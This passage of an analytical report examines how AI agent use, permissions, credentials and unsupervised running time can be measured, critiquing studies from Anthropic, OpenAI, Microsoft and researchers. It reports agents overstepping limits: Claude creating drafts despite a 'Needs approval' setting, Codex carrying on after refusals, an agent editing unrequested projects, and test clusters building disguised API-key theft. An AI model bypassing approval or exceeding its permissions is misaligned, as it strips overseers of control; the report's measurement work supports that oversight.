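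Twelve of the products offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Firms that use them may therefore struggle to report how often their agents acted, even if a regulator asked.

The 2025 AI Agent Index describes products as they were on 31 December 2025. Its website still carried that edition in late August 2026, so it didn't reflect later changes to the products. A new edition would update the descriptions but still couldn't provide usage figures. HubSpot's instructions for switching off approval, for example, don't show how many customers have followed them, and only HubSpot and those customers have records of who did.

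## Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

A model provider's logs record the actions agents requested, so they are better evidence of use than Stein's download figures. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Other companies' software uses this interface to send requests to Claude. The API has thousands of customers, so the sample includes many agents that Anthropic did not build.

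Claude read each call along with its context, such as the customer's instructions and the preceding conversation. It judged how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

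These percentages don't show how often an agent did something irreversible with no person involved. In a sample of a million calls, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, and the 27% with no apparent human involvement is about 270,000. Anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 could be among the 270,000.

### How Claude rated the calls

Claude scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic did not define each level and relied on Claude's general judgement, so it considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than for measuring risk in absolute terms.

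Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each. Retrieving patients' medical records had an average risk of 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency for profit without supervision had only 2.2, despite an autonomy score of 7.7. It isn't obvious why trading scored lower on risk, but a cluster with a low average can include a few dangerous actions. If 990 calls in a cluster check prices and score 1, and ten place large trades and score 10, the cluster's average risk is 1.09. Few clusters in Anthropic's chart have both high risk and high autonomy, but the clusters that look safe could still contain many risky, independent calls.

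Some irreversible actions also have little consequence. Another of Anthropic's clusters consists of automatic meeting reminders, which nobody can unsend but which do little harm if they are wrong. If the wholesaler's agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment is reversible as long as the supplier agrees to refund it, but getting the money back may take a clerk several weeks. The 0.8% may therefore include trivial actions and leave out some more consequential ones.

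Anthropic checked the ratings of human involvement by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it decided that no person was involved, but sometimes reported a person's involvement when there was none. Many requests contain text written by people who aren't supervising the agent, such as a message that the agent is moderating. The wholesaler's agent reads emails in which suppliers ask for payment by Friday, and Claude might mistake one of those suppliers for the agent's supervisor.

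For this reason, Anthropic regards its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. A footnote applies this to the 80% figure, but that figure includes agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions, so 73% is the tighter upper bound. Some of the other 27% of calls may also have been supervised, since Claude could answer that it was unable to tell.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give Claude Code more freedom. It can't check the second explanation for API users, because it doesn't know how experienced they are. The size of the gap is also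 uncertain, because Claude may have wrongly inferred human involvement more often for one kind of task than for the other.

### Why Anthropic can't link calls into sessions

A request from an agent usually includes the earlier conversation, which is why Claude can judge a call in context. But Anthropic still can't link the requests reliably, because a long-running agent may shorten its history to save space, and a sub-agent may start with a new one. The wholesaler's forty copies would send forty streams of requests with almost identical instructions, and Anthropic would have to guess which payment followed which invoice.

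It therefore rated each call on its own, which can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. For example, changing a supplier's bank details is easy to reverse and paying an approved invoice is routine, but an agent that does both in that order may have sent the money to a thief.

The missing links also make it impossible to convert a share of calls into a share of sessions. Suppose that a million calls came from 10,000 sessions of 100 calls each, and that 8,000 of the calls were irreversible. If each irreversible call came from a different session, 80% of sessions would include one. If the irreversible calls were concentrated in as few sessions as possible, they would fill only 80 sessions, or 0.8%. In this example, Anthropic's figure is compatible with any share of sessions from 0.8% to 80%.

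A later Anthropic release, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), gives a very different impression of how often people use Claude for important work. It describes three studies that outside researchers designed and Anthropic ran on its usage data. One, by Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. In more than half, people gave Claude consequential tasks, which the release defines as work that affects others or is hard to undo.

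This is consistent with the 0.8%, because the Stanford lab classified whole conversations, and a conversation can be about something important even if Claude takes no action. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a court is delegating a consequential task, but Claude only writes the text, which the person can still change or decide not to send. The two studies also looked at different products. The 0.8% doesn't show that people rarely trust Claude with serious matters.

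Linking requests is much easier with data from the agent's own software. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software vendor Jellyfish Research, used telemetry from Claude Code and joined the turns into sessions before looking at supervision. Nobody can do the same for the whole API unless the software that customers build also records which calls belong together. Anthropic has called for research across the industry into ways of linking requests without compromising privacy.

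### One per cent of calls, 91% of agents

A random sample of calls gives most weight to the agents that make the most calls. For example, one of eleven agents might write code and make 990 calls in a day, all of them reversible edits, while the other ten each send one email to a customer.

| Type of agent | Agents | Calls | Irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 990 | 0 |
| Email | 10 | 10 | 10 |
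| Total | 11 | 1,000 | 10 |

Only 1% of the calls are irreversible, but ten of the eleven agents (91%) have done something irreversible. The 1% figure is an estimate of how often such actions happen among all calls. A regulator deciding how many agents need a safeguard against mistaken emails would need the 91% figure.

The share of irreversible calls also depends on how many edits the coding agent makes per call. If its developer let it make ten edits per call, the agent would need 99 calls instead of 990. Irreversible calls would rise from 1% to about 9% of the total, even though the agents had made the same edits and sent the same emails.

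The share of agents that take irreversible actions can also be lower than the share of calls that are irreversible. If a single agent instead sends ten emails and 990 other agents each look up one file, irreversible calls are again 1% of the total, but only one agent in 991 has made any. The 0.8% alone is therefore not enough to work out what share of agents took irreversible actions, or even whether it was more or less than 0.8%.

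Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work that takes many calls, such as repeated file edits in software engineering. This also affects the finding that nearly half of the calls were in that field. The Decoder reported that figure as a share of all agentic activity, under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. "Activity" is a fair word for calls, but the headline is about agents, and in the invented example coding accounts for 99% of the calls and 9% of the agents. Offices and shops may have a great many agents that each make only a few calls a day.

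Anthropic could partly correct for this by counting customers, since it knows which account each request came from. It could report the share of accounts that made at least one irreversible call in a month. One coding agent that makes many calls would then not outweigh ten that make few, provided that they belonged to different customers. However, a product developer that sends requests for a thousand wholesalers through one account would count as only one customer.

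### Tests that look real and reviews that leave no trace

The developer of the invoice agent would presumably test it on a simulated bank before selling it, and Anthropic can't reliably tell simulated payments from real ones.

Tests of this kind probably account for many of the most alarming calls in the sample. The riskiest cluster that Anthropic lists, with an average risk of 6.0 and autonomy of 8.0, consists of building hidden ways to steal API keys (credentials that programs use to sign in) and disguising them as ordinary features. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations of models. If half of the 8,000 irreversible calls were tests, only about 0.4% of the sample would be real irreversible actions. The irreversible share of real calls would also depend on how many reversible calls were tests, which Anthropic can't tell either.

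Claude also could not count reviews that happen outside the requests, such as a clerk checking drafted payments on the bank's website. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the involvement that Claude could find in the requests. The share of actions that a person checks could be higher if enough customers review their agents' work elsewhere.

For the same reason, safeguards are hard to judge from the requests. A bank might refuse any transfer above €5,000 even if the agent's instructions don't mention this limit. Claude could also mistake a limit in the instructions for one that the agent's bank token enforces.

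### How small errors can distort a small share

With nearly a million calls, the margin of error from random sampling is about 0.02 percentage points for the 0.8% figure, which is less than the uncertainty from rounding to one decimal place. Mistakes in Claude's labels could cause a much larger error, and a larger sample wouldn't remove them.

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Its sensitivity is the share of truly irreversible calls that it labels irreversible, and its specificity is the share of truly reversible calls that it labels reversible. The calls labelled irreversible are a mixture of correct labels and false alarms:

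observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a hypothetical sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99.5%, the true rate is (0.008 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.4%. The next table shows the true rate for other hypothetical error rates. Its last column assumes a million calls, 8,000 of them labelled irreversible.

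| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | False alarms among the 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.2% | 0% | 8,000 |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.4% | about 5,000 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.9% | about 1,000 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.4% | about 1,000 |

If the classifier is right about 99.5% of reversible calls, it wrongly flags about 5,000 of them as irreversible, because nearly all of the million calls are reversible. Only about 3,000 of the calls that make up the 0.8% would then be truly irreversible. If it were right about 99.2% of reversible calls, the 0.8% could consist entirely of mistakes. Missed irreversible calls have the opposite effect, making the measured rate too low.

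Finding out which row applies takes a lot of checking. Among 200 calls known to be reversible, a classifier with 99.5% specificity would make one mistake on average and would have a 37% chance of making none. Among 5,000 such calls, we would expect about 25 mistakes at 99.5% and five at 99.9%, which is enough to tell the two apart. The human checkers would also have to be more reliable than the classifier. In Stein's study, human checkers agreed with the model on only 81% of tools, although sorting tools into three groups may be harder than deciding whether an action is reversible.

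Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading customers' calls, so they compared Claude's labels with internal data where they could. A classifier that does well on a software company's records might make more mistakes on a hospital's or a wholesaler's, where judging which actions can be undone takes some knowledge of the business.

Anthropic's later guidance, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), covers Anthropic Insights, the tool that produced the data for the three outside studies. It warns that if a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The February study reduced this risk by letting Claude answer "not inferable" or "other".

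The names of clusters need more caution. According to the appendix, the prompts that produce them favour recall over precision, so they catch more real problems but also flag more cases that aren't problems. Claude may call a correct answer "overconfidence" because it contained no hedging, and a cluster's name can sound worse than its typical member. If Anthropic used similar prompts in February, the cluster about stealing API keys may also contain milder work. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories rather than clusters to estimate how common a harm is. This objection applies less to the 0.8%, which comes from a yes-or-no judgement.

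Even a classifier with unknown errors could help detect a trend. If the observed rate doubled from 0.8% to 1.6% while sensitivity stayed at 80%, the true rate would have risen by about one percentage point, whether specificity was 99.5% or 99.9%. The comparison is valid only if the error rates stay the same. If Anthropic repeated the study with a newer version of Claude as the classifier, it would have to run both versions on the same calls to separate a change in agents' behaviour from a change in how the classifier labels calls.

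### Uses that are too rare to publish

To protect its customers' privacy, Anthropic leaves out any cluster with too few tool calls or too few customers. A description of something that only two companies do could reveal what those companies are working on. But this rule may also leave out uses of agents that are dangerous but still rare.

Suppose that Anthropic required at least ten customers per cluster, and that three banks let agents move large sums between accounts. The banks' agents could make 50,000 of the calls in the sample, about 5% of the total, and the results would still omit their cluster. A cluster for a hobby shared by twelve customers would meet the minimum. The 50,000 calls might still count towards the overall percentages, but readers couldn't tell that they involved bank transfers.

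Anthropic Insights also merges some small clusters until they are large enough to publish, so one published cluster may combine quite different activities. If the banks' transfers ended up in a cluster with thousands of harmless requests for account balances, they would be very hard to recognise in the data. The tool can also group the same data differently from one run to the next, so a cluster that first appears in a later release may be an old activity grouped in a new way.

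Future releases may reveal even less about rare uses. Anthropic says in the August appendix that it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, after privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The August release also cannot update the February figures for the API, because the three outside studies used conversations from people on free and individual paid plans, and Anthropic excluded all data from its API, Team and Enterprise customers.

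## Permissions and lasting credentials: granted, effective and used

A provider's logs show what an agent did or tried to do, but rarely what else its credentials would have allowed. An agent that has only looked up suppliers' addresses may hold a key that can delete every supplier's record. The agent could delete those records if it misread an instruction, and so could a thief who copied the key.

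### How an agent gets access

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's own login. An agent on a clerk's laptop can often reach whatever the clerk can, including the accounting software she signed in to that morning.

Many services also offer delegated tokens, usually through a standard called OAuth. The clerk signs in at the service and agrees to a list of permissions, and the service gives the agent's software a token limited to those permissions. The agent never receives her password. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and a personal access token is a similar string that acts for one person's account. Finally, an agent can have its own identity in the firm's identity system, as an employee does.

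| Access through | How long it lasts | Who can end it | Can logs tell the agent from the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's login | Until the person signs out or the login expires | The person or the employer, but this cuts off both person and agent | Usually not |
| A delegated token | Often about an hour, but software may be able to renew it for months | The person, the employer or the service | Yes, if the service records which program holds the token |
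| An API key or personal access token | Until someone deletes it, unless it has an expiry date | Whoever manages the account at the service | Only if the agent has a key to itself |
| Its own identity | Each token is short-lived, but the secret used to obtain it may last for years | The firm's administrators | Yes |

When an agent uses a person's login, it can be hard to tell after an accident which of them was responsible for an action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, examines five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. It identifies four kinds of failure, including services' inability to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

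A delegated token can also cover far more work than the person had in mind when signing in. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (2026) describes a company where developers typically signed in once at the start of a session, and their software reused the stored credentials for every later call to an MCP server. The sign-in record shows that a person was present at the start of the session, but not whether anyone was present during the later calls.

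Ending an agent's access can take more than one step. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 connect onward to another service. The agent has a token for the MCP server, and the server has its own token for the other service, such as an accounting package. If a user disconnects the agent, the server's token may still work.

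Keys and personal tokens often allow much more than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent summarising the open issues in one GitHub project. The agent needs two read-only tools, but an older type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access.

### When the setting doesn't match the behaviour

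An agent's effective permission can be wider than the granted one, as with the wholesaler's bank token, which allows payments above the €5,000 limit. It can also be narrower, if the bank blocks payments that the settings allow. Granted permissions are easier to collect, but these differences make settings an imperfect measure of control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested how well settings predict behaviour in five products: Anthropic's Claude chatbot, its desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT's chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

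The researchers set up each product in a clean environment with a new account, looked through the menus and granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account or a folder. They then asked the agent to do something that needed the permission, repeated the request under each available setting, and finally revoked the permission and tried again. They did most of this in late May and early June 2026. For the Claude chatbot, they could also read the tool calls in the browser's console, a log meant for developers.

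Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking. The logged request contained the field `approvalRequired: false`. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

Claude acted without seeking approval, but this caused no harm because the researchers had asked for a draft, which anyone can delete. When they asked why it hadn't sought approval, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and the researchers couldn't inspect the software. They concluded that an AI reviewer sometimes approves actions under this setting, and the only way they found to switch it off was to remove Claude's access to the tool.

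The software approved the drafts, but this could be seen only in the log. Anyone counting settings would have recorded that a person approved each one.

Once a user gave Claude Cowork permission to read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't revoke it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened, so a list of running sessions would miss this access. The only remedies Michael and Roesner found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

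ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. On another occasion, ChatGPT refused to send an email that the researchers had worded like an attack, so its effective permission was narrower than the permission it had been granted. Codex's behavior came closest to matching its settings. Its AI reviewer was off by default, and users could switch it on or off only for all tools in a session at once.

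Five products from two companies are too few to show how common such mismatches are, and the companies may have changed the software since. But Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found a similar gap between the permissions users select and those that take effect.

The study's other half reviews 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. Twelve enforce permissions by fixed rules or by asking the user. With fixed rules, a tester can learn the effective permission by trying each setting. If an AI model decides case by case, its decision may depend on how the user words the request, and a record of each decision becomes much more important.

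### What developers say they would allow

Software developers make many of these grants themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They asked which requests people would be more or less likely to grant, and which they would never grant.

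| Request or condition | Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely | 98.1% |
| Controlled or isolated environment | More likely | 82.2% |
| Deleting files | Less likely | 69.2% |
| Sensitive data | Never | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Never | 58.9% |
| Full administrator access to the computer | Never | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Never | 23.4% |

These are intentions, and effective permissions may be quite different. A developer who would never give an agent sensitive data may still run it under their own login, with a file of passwords in a folder the agent can open. Salerno and colleagues note that agents rely on the permission systems of ordinary operating systems, which weren't designed for such fine distinctions.

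An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something its user didn't want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. That interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had found a legitimate alternative or a way around the refusals.

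The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, social media and online forums, so the sample may include too many people with strong views about permissions. It also covers only software work. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of personal assistants, found that its 205 participants often granted too much access to data and often too little. People's stated preferences are therefore a poor guide even to what they grant.

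Many of those surveyed would like better records. Some 57.9% wanted lasting information or audit logs, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions.

### What Microsoft's identity system records

Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's identity system that covers agents, already keeps some of these records. According to Microsoft, when an agent acts for a signed-in user, its token can name the user as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor". If the service receiving the token stores both names, its log can show that the agent made a change on the user's behalf.

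Entra's audit log now has an `agentType` field that marks which entries involve an agent. Microsoft also documents an "Is Agent" filter for sign-ins and a field that links each agent to its blueprint. An administrator at the wholesaler could use these to list every agent that signed in last month.

Finding their lasting credentials is harder, because the blueprint holds them. If an auditor checked only the forty copies' identities, the wholesaler would seem to have no lasting credentials, even if the blueprint had a three-year-old secret. The auditor could also miss permissions that the identities inherit from the blueprint.

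Entra also records who is responsible for each agent. An owner manages the credentials, while a sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it keeps its access. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each identity. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) reports that the role can pass automatically to someone else when a sponsor leaves the company. This keeps a sponsor on record, but the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent.

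In November, Microsoft began giving Entra identities to agents from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies when customers connect those platforms to Agent 365. It also introduced a way to connect Agent 365 to some platforms without a stored secret, but this doesn't remove the keys an agent uses elsewhere. Even if all of the more than 50 million registered agents had an Entra identity, Entra's records wouldn't necessarily show which of them also held an API key for a bank.

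Microsoft is adding a feature called Drift Detection, which reports daily on differences between the permissions an organisation intended to give and those it has assigned (Gerke, *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*). It is also adding Dynamic Permissions, which is meant to give an agent only the access a task needs and remove it afterwards (Help Net Security, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, 2026). If Dynamic Permissions works as announced, its records could show when each grant began and ended.

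### How many credentials are static

There is no public count of the credentials that agents hold. The best substitute from researchers is a study by Zhou and colleagues, who counted MCP servers by the type of credential they request. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that responded as live MCP servers. In a check of 100 of these, one was not an MCP server.

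Of the 7,973 servers, 29.00% used a static token or API key, 30.45% used OAuth and 40.55% required no credentials. About 49% of the servers that required credentials used static ones. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

"Static" describes the type of credential, not its age. Somebody may replace an API key every week, while software may keep renewing an OAuth token for a year. The study also counted each server once, whether it had one user or 10,000 agents. It left out servers that run on a user's own computer or inside a company's network.

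Some servers probably appear more than once. When the team examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as duplicates and found 32 that required no authentication after all. If duplicates are more common among one type of server than another, the percentages will be skewed.

Other samples give very different results. An analysis cited in *Agent Authenticator* covered 5,205 open-source servers and found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers on the internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Published code includes many servers that people run on their own machines, where a key is the easy option. The age of the servers may matter too, because MCP at first had no authentication requirement for remote servers and adopted OAuth only in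 March 2025.

There is some direct evidence of keys that remain valid when they shouldn't. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which still worked. The survey covers only keys that people published by mistake, so it doesn't measure what share of all agents' keys are old.

*The Agentic Pulse*, by Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' access, reports that 51% of "external actions" for chatbots with access to company systems use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. "External actions" may mean connections that someone has set up, not actions that a chatbot has carried out. The report also finds that 65.4% of these chatbots have never been used but still have active access, and that 41% of the chatbots with external tools can both read and write. The data come from the vendor's own customers,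 and the report gives the percentages without the number of companies or chatbots behind them.

### Four measures of access

A deployer with good records could calculate four figures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Agents with a lasting credential | Agents holding at least one credential that still works after the task it was issued for, divided by all agents |
| Median credential age | The middle value when all working credentials are ranked by days since issue |
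| Agents with write access to production | Agents able to change systems the business relies on, as opposed to test copies, divided by all agents |
| Permission use | Permissions used in a stated period, divided by permissions granted |

The first should include credentials that an agent can use indirectly, such as a blueprint's secret, and should be accompanied by a count of the credentials themselves. If the wholesaler's forty copies share one permanent bank token, all forty agents have a lasting credential, but the wholesaler needs to revoke only one token.

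Short-lived tokens can make the median credential age meaningless. If each of the forty copies has a token issued within the last hour and they all share one 700-day-old API key, the median age of the 41 credentials is less than an hour. It would be better to calculate the median for lasting credentials only and also report the age of the oldest one.

When counting agents with write access, the deployer should use effective permissions. An agent with a "read-only" setting should be counted if it holds a key that can write. Checking this on a live system takes care, because the obvious test, attempting a write, could alter the system.

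*Ajar* (2026) traces the fourth measure to Stowaway, a 2011 tool that compared the permissions phone apps requested with those their code needed. Many apps requested more than they needed. Companies later applied the idea to cloud accounts. In one vendor's analysis, cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, accounts used only 1% of their permissions. That figure isn't specific to AI agents.

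### An agent with 40 permissions

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent has 40 permissions across the email, accounting and payment systems. Over 90 days it uses six of them, to read emails, open attachments, look up orders, check suppliers, make payments and update the ledger. Its permission use is 6/40, or 15%. Three of the 34 unused permissions would let it delete supplier records, ledger entries and emails.

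An administrator who wants a better score could remove the 31 unused permissions that don't allow deletion. This would raise permission use from 15% (6/40) to 67% (6/9), but the agent could still delete everything it could before. Removing only the three unused permissions that allow deletion would make the agent much less dangerous, but would raise permission use only to 16% (6/37). The wholesaler should therefore report the number of unused permissions that allow deletion alongside the ratio.

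The ratio also depends on the 40 being correct. If the accounting package gave the agent an administrator's key, its effective permissions might be 200, and it would have used 3% of them. Using a permission also doesn't prove that the agent needed it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a tool with more access than necessary over 30% of the time.

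Ninety days may also be too short. If the agent deletes old ledger drafts every January, a report covering August to October would list its permission to delete them as unused, and removing that permission would break the January job. The wholesaler could instead grant the permission for one day each January.

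## Running time without a person: Claude Code and Codex

Permission to delete records is more dangerous when an agent can use it unsupervised all weekend than when a clerk is watching. A list of an agent's permissions doesn't show how long it works alone, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published running times for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each company sells the product it measured, and outsiders can't check the logs.

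The figures are also easy to misread because "hours" can refer to at least four different quantities. Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler asks three agents to check a third of a year's bank statements each, then goes to a meeting. The agents work at the same time, and each finishes in 20 minutes. None can start again until she types something. A bookkeeper would have needed six hours for the whole job.

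| Quantity | What it measures | Bank statements |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time of a turn | From when an agent starts working until it stops | 20 minutes |
| Agent-hours | The running time of all the agents added together | 1 hour |
| Human time | How long a person would need for the same task | 6 hours |
| Unattended time | Time without human input or review while the agent can still act | 20 minutes |

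News reports often give the time a task would take a person, which is also what METR estimates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that agents complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. A turn also ends if the user interrupts it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command.

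The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. A developer who gives Claude Code 50 instructions every working day would have a turn longer than the 99.9th percentile about once a month.

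Anthropic doubts that better models explain the whole increase, because it was smooth and didn't jump whenever a new model came out. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product also improved. It says the later fall may have happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from their holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined tasks at work.

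The argument from smoothness is fairly weak. Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average across all users, which would spread out any jump, especially if people took weeks to switch models. The newsletter Latent Space interprets the same data as a dip followed by a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out.

Jellyfish Research separated its customers' turns by model. The 99.9th percentile turn length for Opus 4.7 went above 150 minutes soon after its release, while Opus 4.6 had stayed between about 70 and 100. By late April 2026 Opus 4.7 had settled near 90 minutes, so the spike may have come from enthusiasts trying it on large tasks.

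### Why turn length can change when supervision doesn't

A faster model shortens turns without making a person more involved. Anthropic offers a version of Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary one. If Claude spent all of a 45-minute turn producing output, the faster version would finish in 18 minutes.

Different agents can also take very different amounts of time to do the same work. In a preliminary experiment, *AgentTime* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuild the same set of programs, each in its own company's coding agent. Claude took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, although they passed similar shares of the tests (65.1% and 60.5%). Both worked alone until they finished, yet measuring autonomy by turn length would make Claude seem nearly five times as autonomous.

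Sub-agents have a similar effect. If one agent checks three sets of bank statements one after another, at 20 minutes each, its turn lasts an hour. If it starts three sub-agents that work at the same time, the turn lasts 20 minutes, but the agent-hours don't change. This could affect many turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share and found that Claude Code used at least one sub-agent in 48% of its sessions.

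New users can lower the 99.9th percentile turn length even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose existing users complete 100,000 turns in a week, 200 of which last more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is the length that 100 of those turns exceed, so it must be above 45 minutes. If new users then add another 100,000 turns, all under 45 minutes, the percentile becomes the length that 200 turns exceed, which is 45 minutes.

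Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans no longer stop by default for approval of each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Turn lengths from before and after that date therefore aren't comparable.

### Agent-hours in Codex

OpenAI's main figures add up the work of all of a person's agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of Codex users: people with personal accounts, people whose organisations pay for a business plan, and OpenAI staff. Four of the six authors work at OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors. The researchers used automated classifiers to analyse the requests without reading them.

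On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of running time. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, or more agents running for part of the day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the figure as "more than 60".

The paper's separate measure of parallel work supports this explanation. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as running at once if their turns were in different threads (separate conversations) and overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two thirds of outside users never ran two at once.

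Running times outside OpenAI were much lower, although the 99th percentile rose by about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individuals during the study. Johnston and colleagues don't consider OpenAI typical, since its employees know the models well and have no usage limits.

Codex's 2.5 hours can be the sum of many turns, while Claude Code's 45 seconds is for a single turn, so the two figures don't show that Codex works alone for 200 times as long. An employee could reach 2.5 hours with one long turn or with 200 turns of 45 seconds, typing a new instruction after each one.

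The total also depends on how OpenAI treats waiting. It counts gaps of up to 30 minutes between a model's responses as running time and removes longer ones, which often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for its user. An agent that works for five separate one-minute periods, with 25-minute waits between them, therefore has 105 minutes of running time. When Baumann and colleagues calculate session time, they leave out any period of more than two minutes in which neither the agent nor the user does anything. Under a two-minute rule, the same agent would have five minutes of running time.

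### Estimating human time

Johnston and colleagues took a random 0.1% of the individual accounts that allow OpenAI to train models on their data. They used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to read the requests and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI. They instructed it to ignore waiting, approvals and the agent's own running time.

By this estimate, the share of users who made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

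These are shares of users, so some of the increase may come from people making more requests rather than requesting larger tasks. If the model estimated, rightly or wrongly, that one request in 200 would take over eight hours, someone who made 20 requests in a month would have about a 10% chance of at least one such estimate, while someone who made 200 would have a 63% chance.

The researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This suggests the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, but contest puzzles are a poor test of whether it can recognise a full day's work. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

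### Turn lengths from outside the two companies

Two other studies give turn lengths for Claude Code:

| Source | Whose turns | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 to January 2026 | All interactive users | about 45 seconds | under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | Customers of a software vendor | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, to September 2026 | Open-source developers who share their logs | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

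All three found that most turns are very short and a few are very long. The exact figures are harder to compare. Jellyfish Research counts in whole minutes and adds one, so it records a five-second turn as one minute. Its median is also one minute, the lowest value the method allows.

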